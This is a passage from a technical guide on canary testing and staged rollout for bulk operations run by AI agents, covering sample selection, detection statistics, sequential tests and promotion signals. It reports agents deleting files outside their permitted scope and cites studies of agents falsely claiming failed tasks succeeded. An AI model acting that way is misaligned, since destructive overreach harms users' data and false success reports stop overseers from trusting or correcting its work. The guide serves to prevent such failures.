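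The operation therefore needs a fresh canary after tuning. The reviewer freezes the new version and draws another 50 pairs that have not been used for tuning. If these reveal another fault and the prompt changes again, they also become tuning material, and the next version needs its own 50. The 4,000 pairs are more than enough to supply these samples.

If an agent tries many versions, a bad one may eventually pass its canary by luck. If each canary has a 90% chance of catching a bad version, there is a 27% chance that at least one of three bad versions will pass. Lonkar compensates by making the test before the canary stricter with each attempt. The allowed probability of error is divided by the square of the attempt number, so the third version gets a ninth of the first one's allowance. Applied to canaries, this means that each new version should face a larger canary than the one before.

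## Choosing the canary slice

A frozen procedure can pass its canary and still fail on the remaining items if those items come from a different list. This happened in April 2022 at Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira. Each Atlassian customer has a *site*, which holds all the products the customer uses.

According to Atlassian's review of the incident (2022), the company wanted to delete an old app, Insight, whose functions it had built into another product. One team requested the deletion and another ran it with an existing script. The script needed the ID of each installed copy of the app, but the first team supplied the IDs of the sites that had the app. Atlassian's deletion service accepted both kinds of ID and, when given a site's ID, deleted the whole site without warning.

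Engineers reviewed the script, but they checked how it called the deletion service, not what the IDs referred to. They also ran it in the staging environment, but the customers' IDs did not exist there, so that test could not have revealed the mistake. Then they ran it on 30 real sites, and it removed the app from all 30 with no side effects. But the IDs for those sites dated from before the misunderstanding and were correct app IDs.

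The next run lasted from 07:38 to 08:01 UTC on 5 April. The script went through its list in order and deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers, some of whom had no access to their products for up to 14 days.

The run on 30 sites was small and used the real system and the same script, as a good canary should, but none of its 30 IDs came from the second list, where the fault was. Every ID on that list was of the wrong kind, so any canary drawn from it would have exposed the error. At the script's average pace, 30 deletions took about 47 seconds, and anyone who then tried to open one of those sites would have found it gone. But the script did not pause, and Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm. By the time the first customer complained, at 07:46, the script had probably deleted about 300 sites.

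The agent should therefore finalize the full list before drawing the canary from it. In the customer merge, the agent saves all 4,000 pairs to a file, then draws the 50 canary pairs and every later wave from that file. If it tested the merge on 50 examples that a colleague sent last week and then searched the table for the rest, it would repeat Atlassian's mistake.

Some checks are quick enough to run on the whole list. Before the run, a script can look up every ID and confirm that it belongs to the right kind of object. At Atlassian, this check would have failed on the first ID.

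### Which fifty pairs to test

The easiest canary is the first 50 rows of the list, because the script can start at the top and stop after 50. This shows whether HubSpot accepts the requests and whether the script crashes immediately, but it is a poor guide to the error rate because lists are usually ordered. If the newest customers come first, most of them may have given a mobile number, so the canary could contain no families with a shared landline and fail to reveal the bad matching rule. If the oldest come first, the canary may contain far more such families than the rest of the list.

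A random sample avoids this problem, because every pair has the same chance of selection. The share of wrong merges in the canary is then a fair estimate of the share in the whole list, though a rough one with only 50 pairs. The agent should use a random number generator to select the pairs, because if it picks ones that look typical, it may leave out the messy ones. It should also record the generator's starting value so that a reviewer can reproduce the draw.

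Random samples often miss rare types. Suppose 40 of the 4,000 pairs include a contact that syncs with Salesforce. A random canary of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing none of them, so the reviewer would probably approve the merge without seeing what happens to the Salesforce sync.

In a *stratified* sample, the agent first divides the list into groups and then draws some pairs at random from each. Four characteristics are useful for most operations:

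- **Type**, such as marketing contacts and contacts that sync with another system.
- **Age**, because old records may follow conventions that the company has since dropped.
- **Size**, because a contact with thousands of activities may exceed a limit that an ordinary one never reaches.
- **Permission**, because the agent may be able to read some records that it can't change. If the canary contains none of these, nobody will learn that HubSpot is going to refuse a tenth of the later requests.

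If the canary contains more of one group than its share of the list, the reviewer has to correct for that when estimating errors in the full list. Say the agent draws 10 of the Salesforce pairs and 40 of the others, and the reviewer finds two bad merges, both among the Salesforce pairs. The raw error rate is 2 in 50, or 4%, which would mean 160 bad merges in the full list of 4,000 pairs. But only 40 of those 4,000 are Salesforce pairs, and 2 of the 10 sampled were bad, so the better estimate is 20% of 40, or eight bad merges.

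Stratifying has limits. Four characteristics with three levels each give 81 combinations, more than a canary of 50 records can cover. The agent can make sure each level appears several times, but the canary may still miss a fault that affects only old, large, synced records. The groups also reflect only the differences somebody thought of. For example, nobody makes a group for households with a shared landline unless they already suspect a problem with them. This is a good reason to draw records at random within each group.

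An agent can also start with the items where an error would matter least, such as employees' own records or customers who have bought nothing for years. This can reveal faults that affect every item, with little harm. But if none of these contacts are in an automated workflow, it can't reveal that a merge removes contacts from workflows.

Starting with the hardest cases has the opposite strengths. The agent can search the list for pairs with different first names or dates of birth, and for telephone numbers that occur in five records. If it handles 50 of these correctly, it will probably handle most ordinary pairs too. If it gets ten wrong, the reviewer learns where the rule is weak but not how many of the 4,000 pairs are at risk. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, has used a version of this method for software updates. Its technology chief told The Register (2019) that after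 employees have tried an update, it goes first to a small group of customers who "do naughty things" with the service.

The methods can share one canary if the reviewer counts their results separately. Suppose the canary has 30 random pairs and 20 difficult ones. If the rule gets 6% of pairs wrong, the random part would still have an 84% chance of containing at least one wrong merge. The difficult pairs would add a good chance of catching any errors the agent anticipated in its search.

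### A harmless canary before a representative one

A representative canary puts some of the company's most important customers at risk, and leaving them out to avoid harm makes the canary unrepresentative. Better selection can't fully remove this conflict, because whatever makes an item safe to damage may also make it behave differently. For example, an employee's test record has no purchase history to lose, so it can't show whether the merge mixes up purchase histories.

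Running two canaries in succession resolves most of the conflict. The first might contain ten pairs of employee or inactive records. It is meant to find faults that would damage nearly everything, and it gives almost no information about the error rate. If it passes, the agent draws a second canary of 50 at random from the remaining list, including important customers. Google recommends a similar sequence for software releases. The first stage is small because nobody knows how the release will behave, and engineers look only for the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests. Later stages are larger and allow subtler comparisons.

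Roughly 180 of the 883 sites deleted at Atlassian belonged to the company itself. If the script had deleted a few of those first, as a harmless canary, and then stopped for a check, no customer would have lost a site. Atlassian now tests every new deletion on its own sites before it moves customers through the process in stages.

The second canary is still necessary because of the landline families. Ten pairs of employees' records are unlikely to include a mother and daughter, so the bad matching rule would probably pass the first canary and not be properly tested until the second.

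Some records may be too valuable to include in either canary. The company can merge the duplicates of its twenty largest customers by hand. It should then leave those customers out of the later waves as well, because neither canary tested records like theirs.

### Records, customers, regions and repositories

A slice can consist of single records or of whole customers, database shards, regions or code repositories. A *shard* is one part of a divided database and often holds the data of many customers. Small units put fewer people at risk and usually provide more information. Fifty pairs from fifty branches of a company reveal more than fifty pairs from one branch, where one clerk may have entered every telephone number in the same unusual format.

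Items that affect each other, such as three records with the same telephone number, must stay in the same slice. If the agent merged two of them in the canary and the third in the last wave, the reviewer would approve a record that the agent had not finished changing. Google gives similar advice for systems that process a piece of work in several steps. Either the canary machines or the control machines should perform all the steps of a given piece, because otherwise a fault in one group shows up in the other's results.

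Larger units make sense when they match the boundaries along which a system fails or recovers. A company that can restore a shard only as a whole may prefer to change one shard at a time, even though this exposes every customer in it. In AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies*, each wave of a software release starts with one "box", such as a single server, and the early waves go where there are few requests. AWS also avoids changing more than one Availability Zone in a region at a time. These zones are physically separate groups of data centres, so a bad change in one leaves the others working. But there are few large units to choose from. If the unit is a region and there are three, as at CloudKitchens, the smallest canary is about a third of the business.

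For a change to many source files, project boundaries often make good slices. Wright's *Large-Scale Changes* describes Rosie, a tool Google uses to split changes that may touch hundreds of thousands of places in its code. Rosie divides a change by project and by who is responsible for each project, keeps files that depend on each other together, and then tests each part and sends it to a reviewer separately. An engineer can find the cause of a test failure fairly easily in a change to 25 files, but finding it in a change to 10,000 files is very hard.

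Rosie submits the parts of a change independently, so a fault that the tests miss can enter many projects on the same day. Slicing also requires the code to work when only some of it has changed. Google's engineers often ensure this by keeping both a function's old and new names working until every project has switched.

The ride-hailing company Uber makes each stage of a large rollout wait until the previous one has succeeded. Its main repository for Go code holds the source for almost 3,000 services, according to Uber (2024), and a single change could affect all of them. Uber's *Controlling the Rollout of Large-Scale Monorepo Changes* reports that, of 500,000 changes, 1.4% affected more than 100 services and 0.3% affected more than 1,000. The company therefore ranks its services from tier 5, the least critical, to tier 0, the most critical. A set share of the services in tier 5 must install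 a large change successfully before it can reach tier 4, and so on up to tier 0. If too many installations fail, the system blocks the change and notifies its author.

This "lowest stakes first" method has a drawback. Uber writes that its critical services in particular have good automatic checks, so the services that receive a change first may be the worst at detecting a fault. The company is considering giving more weight to results from services with a good record of detecting problems. An agent that edits 300 repositories could apply the same idea by starting with a few unimportant repositories that have thorough tests. A repository without tests would be a harmless canary, but its success would provide very little evidence that the edit works.

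### Keeping the effects inside the slice

A small slice limits the harm only if the operation's effects stay inside it. They did not when Claude Code deleted a developer's files, the earlier example of an agent working too fast for anyone to check. The developer reported on Reddit in September 2026 that the agent had deleted 48,218 files from a live project. The most detailed account is Antipov (2026), *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, in Russian. The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script couldn't do this in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first.

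The mirror contained 614 *junctions*, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The developer concluded that the script had followed the junctions into the live project and deleted the files there, while leaving the junctions themselves in place. The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 belonged to the mirror. The deletions also damaged the project's local version history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

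SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the same explanation, but it relies on TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*, which in turn relies on the Reddit post. That post has since disappeared, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The numbers are at least consistent, since 7,332 and 48,218 add up to 55,550, and the mechanism is plausible.

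Whether a canary would have helped depends on the unit used to set its size. A pause after 50 files would have kept the loss small, but a script that paused after one folder of the mirror might already have followed a junction and deleted thousands of live files.

In other reports, the first item alone caused the whole loss. Gizmochina (2026) describes a script by OpenAI's Codex that was meant to remove some temporary folders but reportedly deleted the contents of an entire drive because it mishandled the quotation marks in a file path. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user writes that Codex went beyond the project folder it was supposed to tidy and deleted about 700 GB from the main drive. A test can also cause damage outside its limits. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion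 safeguards*, the agent deleted the directory while testing protections against this kind of accident.

Something other than the agent's own script must therefore enforce the boundary of the slice. Before deleting any files, the agent can resolve all links and list the real location of everything it intends to delete, and a separate program can reject any location outside the mirror. Such a list would have exposed the problem with the junctions before the first deletion, because most of its entries would have been in the live project. The operating system can also block access to folders outside the mirror. Claude Code has a sandbox that does this, but Antipov notes that on Windows it works only with WSL2, an add-on that runs Linux programs.

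For the customer merge, a small program between the agent and HubSpot can check each request against the list for the current slice and reject any other record ID. It can't prevent side effects of permitted merges, such as a stopped workflow or a broken Salesforce connection, so a reviewer should also check records outside the canary. After adjusting for new registrations and other deletions, the reviewer should find that 50 merges reduced the number of contacts by exactly 50; a drop of 60 would mean that something outside the slice had changed too.

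Leaks can also spoil the comparison with the control group. Google warns that when the canary and the control share a database or a network, a bad canary can make both worse, so the difference between them looks small. It recommends also checking fixed standards, such as the longest a customer should have to wait for a page. If the merges slow down the whole database, the merged and untouched records will load equally slowly, but both will fail that standard.

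### Who bears the risk

Companies often choose the same low-value users for every first slice. At Cloudflare, for example, a new release went first to a location that employees used, then to "Guinea Pig" locations for free customers, and only then to the stage the company called "Canary", according to Willison's (2019) summary of Cloudflare's account of an outage.

There is a reasonable case for this order. Free customers get the service without paying in return for the extra risk, and they can usually leave more easily than a hospital or a bank with a long contract. Sparing a large customer also reduces total harm if an outage there would stop ten thousand people from working.

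Reusing the same canary can concentrate the risk on a few customers. Suppose a company runs 50 bulk operations a year on its 50,000 customers, and one in ten is faulty. If the same 50 customers are always the canary, each of them goes through five faulty operations a year. If the company picks 50 customers at random each time, the average customer is in the canary for a faulty operation about once in 200 years. Both methods expose the same number of records to faulty operations during the canary stage.

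A customer's value to the company is also a poor measure of what the customer stands to lose. A one-person business on a free plan may keep its only customer list in the product. Free users may also live disproportionately in poorer countries, in which case a policy based on revenue would send most of the failures to those countries without anyone intending it.

Using the same people every time makes the canary less informative too. Failed tests and repairs leave traces in their records, which gradually stop resembling everyone else's. If free customers have no telephone support, the company may also hear about their problems later than it would hear about paying customers' problems.

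A fairer company would start with its own records, as Atlassian now does, and then use volunteers compensated for the risk, for example with a discount. For the representative canary, it would choose customers at random and exempt anyone who had been in a recent canary. With 50 operations a year, a one-year exemption would exclude at most 2,500 of the 50,000 customers, or 5%, which would hardly distort the sample. The company should also repair any records the canary damaged before it repairs others.

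## How many items a canary needs

A canary drawn at random from the right list can still be too small to include a record that triggers the error. Suppose the company with 50,000 customer records has an agent rewrite every telephone number in international format. The agent's script works, except that it drops the extension wherever a clerk typed it after a slash. Fifty records have an extension typed that way, so the script would damage 0.1% of the table.

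If *p* is the share of records that the operation damages, a record drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such records are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability that the canary contains at least one damaged record is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a script damages a fraction *p* of records, a canary of *n* randomly chosen records has a probability of about 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* of including at least one damaged record. This is the canary's detection power, provided the reviewer recognises every damaged record. If the script damages one record in 1,000, a canary of 100 records has a detection power of 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. In about nine runs out of ten, the reviewer would find nothing wrong and release the script on the other 49,900 records. A detection power of 95% requires (1 − *p*)^*n* to be at most 0.05, so the canary needs *n* = ln 0.05 /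 ln(1 − *p*), or 2,995 records when rounded up.

| Share of records damaged | *n* = 10 | *n* = 50 | *n* = 100 | *n* = 300 | *n* = 1,000 | *n* = 3,000 | Size needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 63% | 95% | >99.9% | >99.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 26% | 63% | 95% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% | 26% | 29,956 |

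The formula treats each draw as if it came from the full list, so the same record could come up twice. A real canary contains each record once. If *D* of the *N* records would be damaged, the exact detection power is

1 − C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For a canary of 100 out of 50,000 the answer is still 9.5%, and the size needed for 95% falls only slightly, to about 2,900. The correction is larger when the canary takes up much of the list. If four of the 4,000 merges in the earlier example would go wrong, the simple formula asks for 2,995 pairs and the exact one for 2,108. Even that is more than half the list, so a canary is a poor defence against four bad merges in 4,000.

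The length of the list hardly matters otherwise. A canary of 100 has nearly the same chance of containing a one-in-a-thousand error whether the table holds 50,000 records or five million. A fixed percentage is therefore a poor rule, since 1% of the merge list is 40 pairs and 1% of five million records is 50,000. It makes more sense to base the canary's size on how much damage the company could repair. If its staff could correct 500 records by hand in the table of 50,000, the canary should be large enough to detect error rates of 1% or more. At a 1% error rate, a canary of 299 records has a 95% chance of including at least one error.

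### What a clean canary rules out

After a clean canary, the reviewer wants to know how high the error rate could still be. The usual answer is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for *p* gives the upper bound

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. Statisticians call this shortcut the *rule of three*, and it works well for samples of more than about 30. A clean canary of 50 merges gives a bound of 5.8% by the exact formula and 6% by the shortcut, so it is compatible with about 230 bad merges among the 4,000 pairs.

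Very small samples require the exact formula. Anthropic's guide suggests trying two or three files first. If three files come out clean, the bound is 63%, so a procedure that ruins 63% of files would still pass the trial one time in twenty.

The probability that the true rate is below the bound depends partly on how likely the procedure was to be faulty before the canary ran, so it isn't necessarily 95%. An agent's tenth run of a proven script deserves more trust than its first run of a new one.

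*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark that measures how often agents cause damage, uses the rule of three to plan its tests. It calls for a few hundred runs in each condition, all without damage, to support a claim that an agent causes damage in fewer than 1% of runs.

If the canary contains some errors, the reviewer can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which *CORE-RL* (2026) applies to the failures of trained control programs. The bound is the error rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 5% of the time. One bad merge in 50 gives an upper bound of 9.1%, and three give 14.8%. Tolerating errors also requires a larger canary. To show that the rate is below 1%, the company needs 299 clean records, or 473 if it allows one damaged record among them. It has to choose between these two plans before the run, because a reviewer who plans for 299, finds one damaged record and then extends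 the canary to 473 gives a bad procedure two chances to pass.

The value of a clean result depends on how much work follows it. After 50 clean records, an error rate of 5.8% would mean about three damaged records if 50 remain, and about 2,900 if 49,950 remain. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out a more complicated case, in which testers want to know whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with four milestones. In the paper's example, the agent has failed all ten attempts at each milestone. If every later failure sends it back to the start, testers can be 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps the milestones it has reached, the same results support that conclusion for only ten attempts.

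A bare report of "no errors" is therefore of little use. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) finds that the counts behind AI developers' published zero and near-zero results measure different things. One OpenAI result counts repeated attempts at a single task, while one Anthropic result counts tasks, each attempted 30 times. Some results have no denominator, and a "0%" may be a small number rounded down. The record of a canary should state how many items the reviewer checked, how the agent drew them and what counted as an error.

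### Why the effective canary is often smaller

All these figures assume a perfect check and independent records. If the check recognises only a share *s* of the damaged records, the detection power falls to

1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*

Suppose a tired reviewer notices 60% of the missing extensions. A canary of 3,000 records then has a detection power of 83%, and reaching 95% takes about 5,000 records. This assumes the reviewer misses records at random. A program that checks only whether each number starts with a valid country code will miss every lost extension, so *s* is zero and no canary is large enough to detect the problem.

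A larger canary also produces more false alarms. If the check wrongly flags one sound record in a thousand, a gate that closes at the first flag will stop about 95% of sound runs when the canary has 3,000 records. Somebody has to look at the flagged records before the run stops permanently.

Records from one source, like the fifty pairs from a single branch, also add less information than their number suggests. Statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*

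1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of records per customer and *ρ* is the correlation between records of the same customer. At *ρ* = 0 these records are no more alike than any others, and at *ρ* = 1 they all succeed or fail together. If the canary's 100 records are contacts at five business customers, 20 at each, and *ρ* is 0.5, the design effect is 10.5. The 100 records are then worth about 100/10.5, or 9.5 independent ones. The upper bound after a clean canary rises from 3% to about 27%. This is a rough figure, because the design effect strictly describes the uncertainty of an average and not the chance of finding no errors at all, but the direction is right.

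Correlation can also cause false alarms. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, describe how Uber tests new app features on a growing share of users. One user can produce many sessions, and a test that treats each session as independent overstates the certainty of its result. When they randomly split a week of data into two groups that had received the same treatment, this test reported a difference too often. They brought the false alarm rate below 5% by sorting the users into ten groups and measuring how much the result changed when they left out each group in turn.

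Random canaries are also poor at detecting errors confined to one group of items, or *stratum*, such as the Salesforce pairs. If 500 of the 50,000 records have an extension and the script damages 50 of these, the error rate is 10% within the group and zero elsewhere. Checking fewer than 30 records from this group gives a 95% chance of finding a damaged one. A random canary needs about 2,900 records for the same chance, because only about 29 of them will have an extension. The agent should therefore report the number of records checked in each group as well as the total.

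### Widening in waves

A canary of 3,000 is large enough to catch a one-in-a-thousand error, but a script that garbles every number would ruin all 3,000 records before anyone looked. Starting small and widening in steps avoids this. Suppose the agent processes waves of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 records and then the remaining 38,890, with a check after each wave. As long as the script stays the same and the order is random, results from successive waves can be pooled. After clean results on 10, 110, 1,110 and 11,110 records, the upper bound on the error rate falls from 26% to 2.7%, 0.27% and 0.03%.

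The expected damage follows from the same formula. Each wave damages *p* times its size, but it takes place only if every earlier wave was clean. The expected number of damaged records is therefore

*p* × [10 + 100(1 − *p*)^10 + 1,000(1 − *p*)^110 + 10,000(1 − *p*)^1,110 + 38,890(1 − *p*)^11,110]

The table compares this schedule with two single canaries, each followed by all the other records at once.

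| Share of records damaged | No staging | Canary of 100, then the rest | Canary of 3,000, then the rest | Waves of 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, then the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50,000 | 100 | 3,000 | 10 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 10 | 300 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 500 | 184 | 30 | 4.3 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 45 | 5.3 | 4.3 |

With the tenfold waves, the expected damage is between four and five records whether the script would damage a tenth or a thousandth of the table. This is because common errors show up in a small wave, and rare ones damage few records even in the large wave that exposes them.

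These figures hold only if the check covers every record in each wave and the damage is visible when the check runs, so they don't apply to errors that take days to surface. No reviewer will read 10,000 records, so the later waves depend on an automatic check. If a reviewer instead reads all of the first ten records and then 100 from each of the next three waves, they will have read 310 of the 11,110 records processed before the last wave. At that point, the chance that they have seen an error that affects one record in a thousand is 27%.

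The rule of three also helps to decide how quickly to increase the wave size. After *n* clean records, the error rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, so a wave ten times as large as everything checked so far could damage about 30 records, whatever *n* is. A company that can tolerate 30 repairs can use tenfold steps, but one that can tolerate only nine should triple instead. If the first wave has ten records, doubling each wave instead of increasing it tenfold lowers the expected damage from a one-in-a-thousand error from 4.3 records to about 1.5, but the run has twelve pauses instead of four. With half an hour of bake time at each pause, the company waits an extra four hours to save about three records.

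The schedule can also adapt to the results. Zhao and his co-authors compared fixed daily steps, such as 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% of users, with a method that calculates each step from a tolerable loss and the results so far. This method resembles the loss budget of Li and colleagues. They tested the schedules on Uber data after artificially shifting a measure by about 5% in the treated group. The adaptive method detected the change after 44 hours on average, compared with 58 for a slower fixed schedule and 52 for a faster one, and exposed fewer users. It exceeded the tolerable loss in 12% of trials, the same as the slower schedule, while the faster one did so in 22%. The adaptive method also completed harmless releases sooner. Zhao and his co-authors warn that other settings could change the ranking.

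Li and colleagues also cover runs with no fixed number of waves. In one of their options, each wave's share of the permitted risk shrinks with the square of the wave's number, so the shares never add up to more than the total.

### Why repeated looks need a different test

Checking more often does no harm if any damaged record stops the run, but it can cause false alarms when some failures would have happened anyway. If, for example, 2% of the company's calls to customers fail on an ordinary day, the reviewer needs to know whether the new telephone numbers have raised that rate. A standard statistical test that compares the changed records with a control group gives a false alarm in 5% of sound runs if the reviewer runs it once. A reviewer who repeats the test every few minutes, and stops the run as soon as it shows a difference, will stop more than 5% of sound runs.

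Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, simulated 100 canaries with no difference between the two groups to measure how often repeated testing raises false alarms. They ran each test after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per group. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 canaries, while a test designed for continuous use raised none. The three worked at Netflix, where they had seen developers repeat single-use tests to try to catch faults early.

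Abraham Wald published the classic solution, the *sequential probability ratio test*, in 1945. The user picks an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one, say 0.1% and 1%, and tracks the ratio of the results' probability under the unacceptable rate to their probability under the acceptable rate. The ratio starts at 1. Each damaged record multiplies it by 0.01/0.001, or 10, and each sound record multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. To keep both kinds of wrong decision near 5%, the user stops the run when the ratio reaches 19 and promotes it when the ratio falls to 1/19.

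With these settings, 326 sound records in a row are enough for promotion. If one record is damaged, promotion requires 580 sound ones. Two damaged records among the first 185 or so stop the run. The reviewer can check the results after every record because the limits already account for repeated checks.

Wald's test requires the user to name one bad rate in advance. Uber's system uses a later variant that averages the ratio over a range of possible differences. Ramesh Johari and colleagues developed this variant into *always-valid inference*, in which the stated chance of a false alarm holds however many times the user checks the results. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) adapts the approach to counts of events such as errors, whose rate may rise and fall during the day. This would suit the failed calls, which are presumably more common at lunchtime.

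At Netflix, the sequential test took 11 seconds to catch a fault that stopped some devices from playing videos, and about 65 seconds to catch a smaller one that made videos start more slowly. Lindon and colleagues write that the previous tests would have needed 30 minutes or more. But Netflix gets a huge number of observations per second, and a company that learns about failed calls a few at a time can't expect such speed.

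The sequential test can be checked at any time, but it is less precise than a test used once. By the formulas in the Netflix paper, its margin of error after 1,000 observations is about twice as large, so it needs roughly four times as much data for the same precision. A run with only four gates can more simply apply an ordinary test at each gate, with a false-alarm rate of 1.25% instead of 5%.

A sequential test also needs a rule for ending a run when nothing is wrong, since it could otherwise continue forever. Lindon and colleagues let the developer set a tolerance and end the test once they can be confident that any remaining difference is smaller. After each check in a staged operation, the gate can then stop the operation, promote it to the next stage or keep collecting data.

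### Forecasting from near-misses

A clean canary doesn't distinguish records that were nearly damaged from records that were never in danger. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this kind of difference to predict when chatbots will give harmful answers too rare to appear in the sample. A model that refuses a dangerous request today may comply on the thousandth attempt, so the researchers measure the probability that each query produces the harmful answer. They can estimate it by sampling many answers, or get the probability of a specific wording of the answer directly from the model.

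They convert each probability *q* to a score, −log(−log *q*), which spreads out the very small values. They plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. The points usually lie close to a straight line, which they extend to forecast the probability for the riskiest query in a much larger set. They forecast the riskiest of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, and 86% of these forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The figure was 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs.

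The same idea might work for an agent that judges each pair of customers separately. The company would take 900 pairs known to be different people, ask the agent about each pair 100 times without merging anything, and count how often it decided to merge. A pair that the agent would merge twice in 100 attempts is a near-miss, which an ordinary canary would almost certainly record as a success. A fixed script has no such probabilities, but one that calculates a similarity score does show how close each pair came to the threshold for merging. It is unknown whether mistakes in record-keeping also follow a straight line.

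The forecast has other weaknesses. It depends on ten data points, so another sample of 900 can give a noticeably different line. Jones and colleagues never extended it by more than a factor of a thousand, and they always drew the small and large sets from the same source. Even if the forecast is right to within a factor of ten, a predicted 1% chance of a wrong merge for the riskiest pair could mean a true chance of 0.1% or 10%. That is precise enough for choosing the size of the next wave, but not for skipping the check after it.

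Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a more serious problem. If the small sample lacks a rare and dangerous kind of input, as in the telephone extensions example, the line describes only the harmless kinds and the forecast is too low. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest risk for all eleven language models they tested.

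One remedy is to train the model so that its highest risks are easier to forecast from a small sample. During training, researchers repeatedly split a set of inputs into a small sample and a large one, forecast the large sample's highest risks from the small one, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error. In one experiment, a game where users try to extract a password from a model, the most dangerous prompts made up 0.32% of the total, so a sample of 44 contained one only about 13% of the time. Training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 in this game, and by a factor of 14 for an agent that had to avoid traps in a maze-like grid.

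A model can also become more predictable by behaving worse. In one trial without safeguards, the forecast improved while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum prevent this by blocking adjustments that would raise a risk score, and with that safeguard the worst risks fell. They have tested the method only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. A company that rents its agent usually can't retrain the model this way and would have to wait for the provider to do it.

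### A small sample before a million steps

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used a small sample to plan a very large run. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 1% of moves wrong would, on average, fail after about a hundred moves.

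A separate language model call chose each move, given the current position and the strategy to follow. Several calls answered the same question, and the system accepted an answer once it led every other answer by a fixed number of votes. This applies Wald's test, with votes as the observations. The necessary lead depends on how often a single call is wrong. If one call in a thousand is wrong, a lead of two votes would give about a 35% chance of a run with no errors, and a lead of three would give 99.9%.

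Meyerson and colleagues first measured the error rates of several models on a random sample of the moves. They used the results to estimate how large a lead in votes each model would need and what the full run would cost with it. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, with a lead of three votes, and the full run made no errors.

The puzzle is much easier to sample than most bulk operations because the correct answer to every move is known in advance, all the moves are alike, and a wrong answer in the sample damages nothing. But the study also shows that an average from a small sample can miss a few unusually hard moves. Voting works only if different calls rarely make the same mistake. In two trial runs on 10,000 sampled moves, no move went wrong both times, but by the rule of three, the full puzzle could still contain up to about 300 moves that would. A few moves did turn out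 to be far harder than the rest, for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The system got them right partly because it discarded overlong or badly formatted answers, which were often confused.

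## Which signals justify widening

A canary can contain damaged records and still pass, because it exposes an error only if somebody checks something that the error has changed. A *promotion signal* is an observation of a finished slice that counts for or against starting the next wave. Bulk operations have four kinds:

- **Tool success:** the service accepted the request and reported no error.
- **Intended change:** the item is now in the state the user wanted.
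- **No side effects:** nothing else has changed.
- **Downstream health:** the people and systems that depend on the data are unharmed.

A tool's report of success is the easiest signal to collect and the weakest. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) distinguishes the response an agent receives from the effect its action has. A request can take effect after the agent has stopped waiting, and a service can report success after applying only part of a change. An agent that ignores this difference may repeat an action and still report success.

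The agent's own summary is also a poor signal for widening. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared what customer-service agents told simulated customers with what the database contained. The agents claimed to have done the job in almost half of the failed airline and retail tasks. The rate was only 3% in failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, though Advani cautions that one such domain can't prove that the checking made the difference. False reports can also spread to other systems. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that said it had booked flights without ever confirming the booking, then added both flights to a real calendar.

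A program has to read the record back to find out whether the intended change is present. Mansoor and colleagues write a *postcondition* for each action, a statement that is true only if the action has had its full effect. The program that tests it can read data but not change it, and returns true, false or unknown. It has to check the record's contents as well as its existence. For an invoice, it compares the invoice number and the amount. For a customer merge, the combined record should list both original IDs, keep the primary record's values and contain both records' activities. The check on activities may return "unknown" in the first half hour after the merge, because HubSpot can still be syncing them.

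The preview makes this check easier because it already lists the values each combined record should have. After the merge, a program compares those values with the real records, field by field, and lists every discrepancy.

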